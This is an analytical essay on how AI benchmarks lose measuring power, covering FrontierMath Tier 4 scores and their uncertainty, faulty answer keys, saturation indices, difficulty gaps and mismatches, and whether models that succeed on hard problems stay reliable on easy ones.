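If the 41 scored problems are a random sample of all the problems of this kind that mathematicians could write, the standard error of a score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share solved and n is the number of problems. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 out of 41, so its standard error is 5.1 percentage points. Its 95% range by Wilson's method is about 74% to 95%, and the range for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 40 out of 41, is 87% to nearly 100%. I used Wilson's method because the simple formula is unreliable near 0 and 100%. One problem is worth 2.4 points, which is the difference between the 87.8% that OpenAI lists for Fable 5 and the 90.2% that 量子位 lists.

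Both models faced the same problems, so only the problems that one solved and the other missed can separate them. Astra missed one problem and Fable 5 missed five. If Fable 5 also missed Astra's one, they differ on four problems, all in Astra's favour, and two equally good models would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. If Fable 5 solved the problem that Astra missed, the split is five to one, and equally good models would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. These scores therefore do not establish that Astra is better than Fable 5 at Tier 4 problems. Chance would produce Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5, which solved 30, less than 1% of the time, so the scores do separate those two models.

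The same model can also solve different problems from one run to the next. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

Technical failures also matter on such a short test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% after Epoch marked three problems wrong because Google's servers kept returning errors. Those errors could have lowered the score by up to six percentage points.

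### Models that all scored zero

Models with a wide range of ability can score zero. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would solve none of 48 nearly a quarter of the time, and one with a 6% chance would do so one time in twenty. Even o4-mini's lead of three problems over the models at zero could be luck. When two equally good models solve three problems between them, one of them solves all three about a quarter of the time.

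All-or-nothing marking makes this worse. A footnote in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives a crude model. If a problem takes k steps and an AI model gets each step right with probability p, it solves the problem with probability pᵏ. With ten steps, the results are as follows.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
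|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Suppose solving a Tier 4 problem means getting ten equally hard, independent steps right. A model that gets 30% of steps right and one that gets 50% right would both almost certainly score zero on the tier, though the second is much better at mathematics. Improving from 80% to 95% per step, however, would raise the score from 11% to 60%. Real problems don't have this simple structure, but the arithmetic helps explain how scores could stay near zero and then climb most of the scale within a year, even if the models were improving steadily.

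### Faulty problems as a third kind of ceiling

Besides question ceilings and grade ceilings, a test can have a ceiling caused by wrong answer keys, because correct answers to the affected questions are marked wrong. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, a perfect mathematician scores 90%. This ceiling is harder to notice than the other two because scores level off well below 100% and the remaining problems just look hard.

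Epoch found that one of its public problems contained a mistake and that several models had been correctly answering the question as printed. In January 2026 it found faults in two scored Tier 4 problems, one in the checking script and the other in the question. It concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro deserved credit for both, which is worth about four percentage points on a 48-problem test.

For a long time Epoch thought such faults were rare. In 2024 second reviewers checked a random sample of problems and found errors in about one in 20. In October 2025 Epoch gave its original estimate as 7%, said it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026 Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version addressed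 errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, and it corrected 12 in Tier 4 and removed seven, leaving 338 of the original 350.

The early reviewers probably missed so many errors because the problems are so hard. A specialist may need hours or days to solve one, and a reviewer who reads the author's solution can easily repeat the author's mistake. By 2026 AI models could solve many of the problems independently. 量子位 reports that OpenAI noticed more errors than expected during its testing. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one. The low early scores had also helped to hide the errors, because a wrong answer key barely affects the results when every model gets nearly everything wrong.

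This method misses a faulty key when the models make the same mistake as the author, because their answer then matches the key. The removals may also have made Tier 4 slightly easier for reasons unrelated to faulty keys, if the dropped problems were among the hardest. Epoch dropped 14% of Tier 4 but less than 2% of Tiers 1 to 3.

Epoch found that the models ranked in much the same order on version 2 but all scored higher. Faults in the original problems that affected every model alike would lower all the scores in this way, and would also narrow the gaps between them. If no model could earn a point on the 38% of Tier 4 problems with errors, two models that solve 88% and 73% of the sound problems would have scored about 54% and 45%, a gap of nine points instead of 15.

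The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how much of the progress in 2026 was real. The Tier 4 score rose 50 points, from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on version 1 to Fable 5's 88% on version 2. If Fable 5 would have scored 54% on version 1, better models account for 16 points of that rise and the repairs for 34. The repairs therefore explain at most about two-thirds of the rise, since models must have earned credit on some of the faulty problems. But the repairs must explain some of it, because scores were higher across the board on version 2.

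A faulty question does less damage in a GCSE than in FrontierMath. Exam boards set grade boundaries after marking the papers, so a question that nobody can answer lowers the marks and the boundaries together. FrontierMath has no grade boundaries, and readers naturally compare its percentages with 100%.

Some benchmark makers knowingly accept such a ceiling. FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch benchmark, asks for mathematical objects that nobody has found and that may not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite Epoch's estimate that 10% to 40% of these problems have no solution of the required kind.

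### What seemed out of reach in 2025

In October 2025 Epoch tried to estimate how much of Tiers 1 to 3 the models of the day could solve at all. The best single run had scored 29%. Epoch ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times, and the share of problems it solved at least once rose to 46%, though each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. Across every run of every model Epoch had on file, AI had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch guessed that with further attempts this share would level off below 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time.

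The audit undermined that conclusion. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, or proportionally about 124 of the 290. As of October 2025, 125 problems had never been solved. If these were the same problems that Epoch corrected or removed, the models of 2025 had together solved nearly every sound problem in Tiers 1 to 3.

That is very unlikely. Models had solved a larger share of the lower tiers than of the higher ones, so difficulty was clearly holding them back. By then they had solved only nine of the 48 problems in Tier 4, although more than 60% of that tier was later found to be sound. But the estimate of 20% depended on an error rate of at most 10%, and the true rate was four times as high. Repeated attempts could not have revealed this, because a model can fail a hundred times either when the answer key is wrong or when the problem is very hard.

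Epoch had also projected that a model would reach 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 passed 70% in June, on the corrected problems.

### One model, the same score on easy and hard tiers

Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% of those in Tier 4, the hardest tier. If the tiers measured difficulty for machines, its score should have been lower on Tier 4.

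Earlier models did score lower on Tier 4. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 19% on Tier 4, a gap of nearly three standard errors. This gap makes Tier 4 about one logit harder than Tiers 1 to 3 in the one-parameter model of item response theory. With the same gap, a model that scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 would get about 72% on Tier 4, or 30 of the 41 problems, whereas Fable 5 solved 36.

Part of this may be chance. The standard error of the difference between Fable 5's two scores is about 5.5 points, so its true success rate on problems like those in Tier 4 could well be several points lower than on the others. The one-logit gap is also uncertain, because it comes from version 1 and rests on only nine problems that Gemini 3 Pro solved. The gap may have narrowed without disappearing.

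Another likely reason is that the tiers describe what is hard for people. A research problem may be hard for a mathematician because it needs obscure results from a narrow field, or a very long calculation. A model is trained on far more of the literature than any one person could read, and it can test thousands of cases by computer. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, found that the solutions to two of his Tier 4 problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. In Epoch's 2025 experiments, ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 that no other system had solved.

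Shortcuts don't explain every solution. Pantone also wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, and he told Epoch that GPT-6 Astra's method was close to his own.

Errors that the audit missed could also distort the comparison. Each Tier 4 problem has been solved by at least one model, so no remaining error in that tier makes a problem impossible. Tiers 1 to 3 may still contain a few impossible problems, which would lower every model's score on the supposedly easier tiers. The 87% also combines all three of those tiers. If Fable 5 did best on Tier 1, as earlier models did, its Tier 3 score could be below 87% and therefore below its Tier 4 score.

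The tier was a useful guide to difficulty for models that solved less than half of the problems, but not for Fable 5, at least as far as one can tell from 41 problems. A high score on Tier 4 also doesn't mean that a model works like the professors who wrote the problems, since it may have found an easier way to the answer.

### Above the top of Tier 4

By September 2026 Tier 4 was no longer much use for telling which of the leading models was best. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra was still two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI also had a far harder set of problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, but it reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of them earlier that year.

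Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had solved by August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This removes the risk of a faulty answer key, and a false statement still works as a problem because the model can disprove it. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. Astra solved two of the 68. Claude Fable 5, its successor 5.1, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Models that had scored between 83% and 98% on Tier 4 were back at the floor, where a lead of two problems is weak evidence of how much they differ.

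These scores depend on the budget and the format as well as on mathematical ability. With more attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000, Astra solved five of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that AI systems and people had solved 17 by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. A model can also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

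First Proof falls between these extremes. It tests AI on research problems whose authors have solved them but not published the proofs. First Proof (2026) reports that thirty expert reviewers graded the third round in October. Astra got seven of the ten problems right, a system built on top of it got nine, and a system based on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, got none. Because the reviewers read whole proofs, they could also find weaknesses that FrontierMath's checking script cannot detect. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. But the round had only ten problems, so each was worth ten percentage points, and the reviewers have to repeat their work for every new model.

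## How often AI benchmarks stop measuring, and which difficulties they miss

FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated 14 months after it opened. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined how common this is in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, including FrontierMath. They selected most of these from AI developers' 2022 to 2025 reports, choosing benchmarks that appeared in at least five, and added others to represent less common kinds, such as multilingual tests. For each benchmark, they used the top five models' scores from a public leaderboard. By their index, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated.

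### The spread of the top scores against their error

The index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the error in that gap. For each score s, Akhtar and colleagues use the standard error √(s(1 − s)/n), but they replace n, the number of questions, with its square root, because otherwise the few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions would seem almost free of error. They combine the errors of the two scores, divide the gap by the result to get a ratio R, and compute

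index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. Using the square root of the number of questions, about 22, in place of 500 gives an error in the gap of 3.4 percentage points. R is therefore 1.0/3.4, or about 0.30, and the index is 0.92. The last column of the table shows the index calculated with the ordinary error, which uses the full number of questions.

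| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Error used (points) | Index | Index with the ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 11.4 | 9.3 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

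With the ordinary error, only LiveBench would still count as highly saturated. A larger error may be justified because leaderboards differ in their prompts and scoring, which the ordinary formula ignores. But using the square root of the number of questions is a convention, and the finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends on it. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed at the same level on the five-level saturation scale. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

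Other researchers test for saturation differently. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the models score above 80%. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares the best model with the median one, and excludes only four benchmarks because the gap is too small. A benchmark can fail to separate the five best models and still rank weaker ones well. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers of leading models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report scores on MATH-500 or MMLU, the benchmarks where Indian models do best.

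### Age, secrecy and expert authors

Older benchmarks were somewhat more often saturated, with 54.5% of those more than five years old saturated compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. With so few benchmarks, this difference could easily be chance. Age was also one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression on many properties at once. The other was the number of questions, partly because the index is calculated using that number. If MATH-500 had 2,000 questions and the same scores, its index would be 0.84 instead of 0.92.

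Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to a familiar test. A simpler explanation is that older benchmarks contain questions written to challenge weaker models. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

The study found no sign that keeping the test questions private prevents saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturated at the same rate as the rest, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the four had saturated, so even that result would have been weak evidence that privacy helps. Keeping questions private stops models from memorising the answers, which makes a high score more believable, but it cannot stop scores from rising when models really improve.

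Expert-written benchmarks were less likely to be saturated than crowdsourced ones, even at similar ages. Among the expert-written ones, ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, remained unsaturated. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Expert authorship also doesn't guarantee that a benchmark stays unsaturated. The study lists both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as expert-written, and GPQA Diamond's index is above 0.8 by the same formula.

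### Models stuck together below the ceiling

LiveBench has the highest index in the table, yet the best models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top models are too close to tell apart but could still score higher. In saturation proper, the top models are also close to the maximum score.

The index does not separate saturated benchmarks from stagnant ones. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so the researchers use the best score so far as a stand-in, which always puts the best model at the ceiling. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be stagnant rather than saturated.

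The difference matters because stagnation can end without any change to the test. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of a plateau that a new type of model can break. A plateau can also come from faulty marking, as on FrontierMath. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Better models cannot get past such a plateau until someone repairs the tests.

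### When the mix of difficulties is wrong

A benchmark that still separates the best models can mislead in other ways. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places every question on a difficulty scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). A model has some chance s(z) of solving a question of difficulty z, and its benchmark score is the average of s(z) over the questions. The score therefore depends on how the questions are spread across the scale as well as on how good the model is.

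Suppose two models do equally well on the easiest questions, and the better one's lead grows steadily with difficulty, reaching 40 percentage points on the hardest. Over questions spread evenly along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, it leads by 20 points on average. On a benchmark with four questions, at difficulties 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, it leads by 10. Sun and colleagues call this fault "measure mismatch", meaning that the benchmark's mix of difficulties differs from the mix that matters to the user.

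They measure it by the average distance the questions would have to move along the scale to match the target mix. Mathematicians call this the Wasserstein distance, W. Four evenly spread questions would be at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the four in the example would have to move by 0.025, 0.175, 0.325 and 0.475, and W is 0.25. Sun and colleagues then prove that

|lead on the benchmark − lead on the target mix| ≤ L × W

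where L is the most that the lead can change per unit of difficulty. In the example L is 0.4, so the distortion can be at most 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 points, which is exactly what happened. It follows that if one model leads by more than L × W on the target mix, the benchmark must put the two models in the same order. A smaller lead could be reversed.

The target mix of difficulties depends on what the benchmark is for. Someone choosing a model for routine office work might want mostly easy questions. For users without a specific purpose, Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread and prove a theorem that supports it. Suppose one model leads by 10 points on average over the whole scale, but nobody knows at which difficulties. An even spread shows a 10-point lead wherever the advantage lies, while any other mix shows a smaller lead if the advantage is concentrated where that mix has the fewest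 questions.

Examinations can have the same fault, as OCR's 2005 trial did when it set so few A-grade questions on the higher tier.

### Progress inside a gap

The other fault Sun and colleagues describe is a coverage gap, a range of difficulty in which the benchmark has no questions. They measure it by G, the largest difference in difficulty between neighbouring questions.

Suppose a benchmark has ten questions, with difficulties from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 but none at 0.5. In order of difficulty, a model's chances of solving them are 95%, 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5%, so its expected score is 50%. Training then raises its success rate from 25% to 75% on problems between 0.42 and 0.58, and changes nothing else. This would add 8 points to its expected score if the questions were spread evenly over all difficulties, but its expected score on this benchmark stays at 50% because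 there are no questions in that range.

Repeating the test does not help. After a thousand runs the researchers would know both scores very precisely, but both would still be 50%. If they added a question of difficulty 0.5, the expected score would rise from 47.7% before training to 52.3% after it.

Sun and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a model's success rate rises by at least a fixed amount over a range of difficulty of width w, and researchers use a statistical test that wrongly detects progress 5% of the time when there has been none.

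- If w ≤ G, the improvement may fall entirely inside the gap. In that worst case the test detects it only 5% of the time, however many runs there are.
- If w > G, at least one question must lie in the stretch that improved, and with enough runs the chance of detection approaches 100%.

A coverage gap loses information in the middle of the scale, while ceilings and floors lose it at the ends. A gap could open between two tiers if the easier one stops at a lower difficulty than the harder one starts. The overlap between GCSE tiers guarded against this, but separate AI benchmarks have no such arrangement. A model could improve a good deal beyond the level of FrontierMath's Tier 4 before its score on the unsolved Erdős problems moved.

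### What 25 benchmarks leave out

Sun and colleagues measured both faults by estimating the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks. They used the one-parameter model of item response theory, adding an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice tests. They ran 12 language models of very different strength on 21 of the benchmarks, up to 32 times per question. For the other four, which consist of longer, multi-step tasks, they used existing results from at least 15 models.

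Ten of the 25 had a mismatch of 0.10 or more from an even spread, and eight had a gap of 0.10 or more. The table gives examples. Its last column shows how large the largest gap would be on average if the same number of questions were scattered at random, with one at each end of the scale.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mismatch | Largest gap | Largest gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 (school mathematics competition) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.109 |
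| AIME24 (harder mathematics competition) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.137 |
| AIME26 (the same competition in 2026) | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.137 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| BBH-5 (logic puzzles) | 250 | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.002 |

The gaps in the AIME papers are about as large as chance would produce with 30 questions. Sun and colleagues reply that these still count as gaps whatever their cause, which is true, but a longer test would fix gaps caused by chance. The gaps in HumanEval and BBH-5 are about five times as large as chance would produce, so test length does not explain them. HumanEval is also the only one of the 25 benchmarks to reach 0.10 on both measures. Among the others, mismatch occurred in longer benchmarks and gaps mostly in short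 ones.

These measures cannot detect a ceiling. Sun and colleagues scale difficulty from 0 at each benchmark's easiest question to 1 at its hardest, so there is never a gap above the hardest question. The largest gap in MATH-500 is only 0.058, although the best models answer almost every question correctly. Because each benchmark is scaled separately, a gap of 0.1 can also be a larger step in difficulty on one benchmark than on another.

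### Three extra questions

Sun and colleagues also built BenchFill, a method for filling gaps. It picks a large gap and targets the middle. A language model rewrites existing questions of similar difficulty, and the 12 test models attempt the new versions, which gives an estimate of each version's difficulty. The versions closest to the target become the starting point for the next round, for up to eight rounds. Another model checks the answers, and at least three human experts review the final choice.

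One AIME question, with a difficulty of 0.750, asks for the expected number of regions when two diameters and 25 random line segments divide a disk. For a target difficulty of 0.671, BenchFill produced a version with one diameter and eight chords, which had a difficulty of 0.674.

Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks cut the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%, and by 33% on average. Three perfectly placed questions would have cut it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method cut it by 18%.

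They then tested whether filling a gap helps detect progress. They trained three models so that each improved around one gap in an AIME benchmark, and ran every question 32 times before and after training. None of the three gains was significant on the original 30 questions, but all three were significant after one BenchFill question was added. The last column below is derived from the other two.

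| Benchmark and model | Gain on the original 30 questions (points) | Gain with one question added (points) | Gain on the added question alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24, Olmo-3.1-32B-Think | 0.1 | 2.4 | 72 |
| AIME25, Phi-4 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 84 |
| AIME26, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.2 | 3.4 | 100 |

Llama went from never solving the added question to always solving it, while its results on the other 30 barely changed. This shows that a benchmark can miss a real change in a model. It is weaker evidence that the model improved at a particular level of difficulty, since it may have learned only one kind of problem. The simpler rewriting method also produced a question for the AIME25 gap, and Phi-4 solved that question slightly less often after training. The simpler method's AIME25 questions were, on average, only 0.016 from their target difficulty, so if Phi-4 had improved on all problems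 of that difficulty, it should probably have improved on that question too.

### Whether difficulty is a single scale

The one-parameter model is used to find faults in benchmarks, but its assumptions rule out some of the effects those faults could have. It assumes that a stronger AI system has a better chance on every question, so a different mix of questions can change the size of its lead but never reverse it. It also implies that a system that improves does so at every difficulty, so it can't represent progress made only at the difficulties a benchmark misses.

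Gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulties do little harm if AI systems fit the one-parameter model. If the questions span four logits, a gap covering 20% of that range is 0.8 logits wide. A system in the middle of the gap is 0.4 logits from the nearest questions, and each of these gives 96% as much information as a question placed exactly at its level. Gaps therefore matter only to the extent that AI systems depart from the model.

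*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) assumes a single scale of difficulty in its economic model of benchmarks, and some evidence supports a single scale. In *Zipbench* (2026), the results of 20 language models on four benchmarks were consistent with one order of difficulty. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one general ability may dominate language models' results because they all begin by learning to predict internet text. In Sun and colleagues' own data, the one-parameter model did better on a standard criterion that penalises extra complexity for 21 of the 25 benchmarks.

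The exceptions, however, include AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25, three of the four benchmarks with the largest gaps. By the same criterion, the better model for these three is one in which some questions separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others, though Sun and colleagues could not fit that model reliably. Such differences between questions are easier to see with more systems. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used results from up to 192 language models and rejected the assumption of equally sharp questions on all eight of their benchmarks. Those benchmarks test safe behaviour, which may be less uniform than mathematical skill.

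A benchmark may also mix several abilities. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that a method that assumes one ability cannot detect this. Sun and colleagues tried models with two and three abilities, but most of the fits failed, which shows that they had too little data, not that one ability is enough. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) found that a single component accounted for 64% of the variation in MMLU's high school psychology section but only 21% in high school mathematics. Sun and colleagues also found several of their largest gaps in mathematics. In their favour, systems that did better overall on the AIME papers seldom did worse on an individual question, so the order of difficulty there looks fairly consistent.

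### A dozen models and an even spread

Twelve models is a small sample for estimating difficulty. Sun and colleagues re-estimated difficulty with each model left out in turn, and the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. But each new estimate used 11 of the original 12 models, so close agreement was likely. Comparing estimates from two separate groups of models would be a stricter check. Running the same model 32 times is no substitute for testing more models because repeated runs reduce noise but do not add independent test-takers, as Takayama and Shimizu explain.

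The largest gap is a less reliable measure than the mismatch because it depends on the positions of just two questions. Its standard error was between 0.017 and 0.041, compared with about 0.011 for the mismatch. AIME26's gap of 0.119 is therefore not clearly above the 0.10 threshold. Estimates at the ends of the scale are also weak. If none of the 12 models solves a question, the results show only that it is hard, and its estimated difficulty depends on what the researchers assumed beforehand. Every other question is then placed on the scale relative to those end points.

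The even spread is the easiest assumption to change, because anyone can replace it with another target. It is a poor choice for ranking the best models. A test for that purpose should have most of its questions near those models' level, where Esposito and Zhang expect the useful information to be. However, this would count as a mismatch under Sun and colleagues' measure.

Spreading question difficulty more evenly helped rank models of very different strength. Sun and colleagues removed questions from eight mathematics benchmarks to make the spread of difficulty more even, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while removing questions at random left it at about 0.90. About 60% of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.60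 to 0.79. The correlation did not change on three of the eight benchmarks.

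## Whether success on hard tasks implies success on easier ones

Developers who stop reporting scores on saturated benchmarks such as MMLU assume that a model that does well on harder tests would still do well on the old ones. Every tiered system relies on the same assumption. A pupil who gets a 7 on the higher tier of GCSE mathematics doesn't sit the foundation papers, but people take for granted that the pupil would do well on them.

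Taken strictly, the assumption means that each candidate gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong above it. No real examination works like that, and in the GCSE some questions proved harder than others written for a higher grade. The one-parameter model implies something weaker, that any candidate is more likely to get the easier of two questions right. Under this model, a candidate who gets 73% of the hard questions right should get 95% right when the questions are two logits easier, which is still one mistake in 20. For the error rate to fall to one in 1,000, the questions would have to be about six logits easier than the hard ones.

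If success on hard tasks does not imply success on easier ones, a score on a hard tier gives no assurance about easier work that nobody tested. Suppose a company picks a model to read 10,000 invoices because it solved 98% of a set of research problems in mathematics. If the model misreads 1% of the invoices, it will get 100 wrong, and the mathematics score would not have predicted this. Higher-tier GCSE papers offer some protection because they also contain questions at grades 4 and 5, which the foundation tier covers. FrontierMath's Tier 4 lacks this protection because it contains only very hard problems.

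### Mistakes at the easy end, 2020 to 2023

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 language models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and reworked text, for example by putting a list in alphabetical order. Each task came in 15 phrasings, and the models gave about 4.2 million answers in total.

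The researchers surveyed people, mostly non-experts, about how hard the tasks were. They looked for measurable features that matched the replies, such as the number of carries in a sum, and used them to estimate the percentage of people who would fail each task. The estimate was 35% for adding 24427 and 7120, and 50% for unscrambling "ngiotuq".

On average, success fell as difficulty rose for almost every model and task. But the models also made mistakes on the easiest tasks. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks. Zhou and colleagues found no range of easy tasks in which a user could count on a right answer, except with GPT-4 on science questions, where its answers were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

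The newer models also more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In a second study, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. The only tasks on which they rarely did so were easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

"Easy" in this study sometimes meant only "easier than the rest". The three example questions about cities have difficulty ratings of 92, 93 and almost 100, so most people might fail even the easier questions in that set. The study is also dated, because it left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as all the leading ones do today. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but they picked the examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how common the failures were.

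*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) measured this inconsistency using pairs of questions, one strictly harder than the other. When GPT-4 solved the harder question, it also solved the easier one 92.2% of the time. Stronger models were usually more consistent. This is more encouraging than Zhou's result, in which larger models were no better at avoiding mistakes on easy tasks.

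### Mistakes that belong to the question

Some apparent failures are correct answers to bad questions. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), researchers removed or corrected faulty and ambiguous questions in benchmarks that most people considered solved, and checked every remaining error by hand.

In eight of 14 benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors. Cleaning the questions reduced the average number of errors per model from 56.2 to 9.9 on one benchmark, but only from 16.6 to 15.0 on another. Faulty questions had exaggerated the number of errors, in some cases tenfold, but almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark after the cleaning. The models dated from early 2025, and the same check on current models might find very few real errors.

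### Small changes to a task the model can do

A model that solves an easy task once may fail when somebody words it a little differently. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure, reliable@10, which gives credit only if the model handles all ten slightly different versions of a request. On requests that limit the number of words in the answer, GPT-5 scored 96% on ordinary accuracy and 88% on reliable@10, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 83% and 40%.

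If each version carried the same independent risk of failure, the stricter scores would have been about 66% and 16%. The actual scores are much higher, which suggests that failures cluster on certain requests. This helps users who can find out which requests those are. The stronger model was also reliable on far more requests than the weaker one, though not on all of them.

Adding irrelevant information to a problem can lower accuracy more than rewording it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), researchers gave language models a graduate economics examination and added a misleading detail to some of the problems. The detail lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.6 percentage points on average, and by 21.4 points on problems that a model otherwise got right at least half the time.

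Distractions lowered scores most on problems that the models rated as easy. Part of this may be a floor effect, since a distraction can't lower the score on a problem that the model never solves. Models rated the very hardest problems as hard, but below that level their ratings had little relation to their success, so a user could not have ensured reliable answers by asking the model which problems were easy.

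*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) on GAIA, a benchmark with three levels of difficulty. The agents' robustness to small changes in a task did not vary systematically with the level. Their consistency from one run to the next rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others. A rise is hard to interpret, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

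The reasons a capable model might fail at a simple problem are not well understood. One possible reason is that it treats the problem as harder than it is. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), researchers shifted the internal activity of language models towards the pattern for easy problems. The answers became shorter and more accurate, and a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, repeated itself less. Much larger models may not have the same weakness.

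### Easy for whom?

This depends on who decides what counts as easy. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated how hard each question was for machines without relying on people's opinions. They collected the results of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on each of six benchmarks and fitted the one-parameter model to them. They then compared these estimates with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and the number of solution steps.

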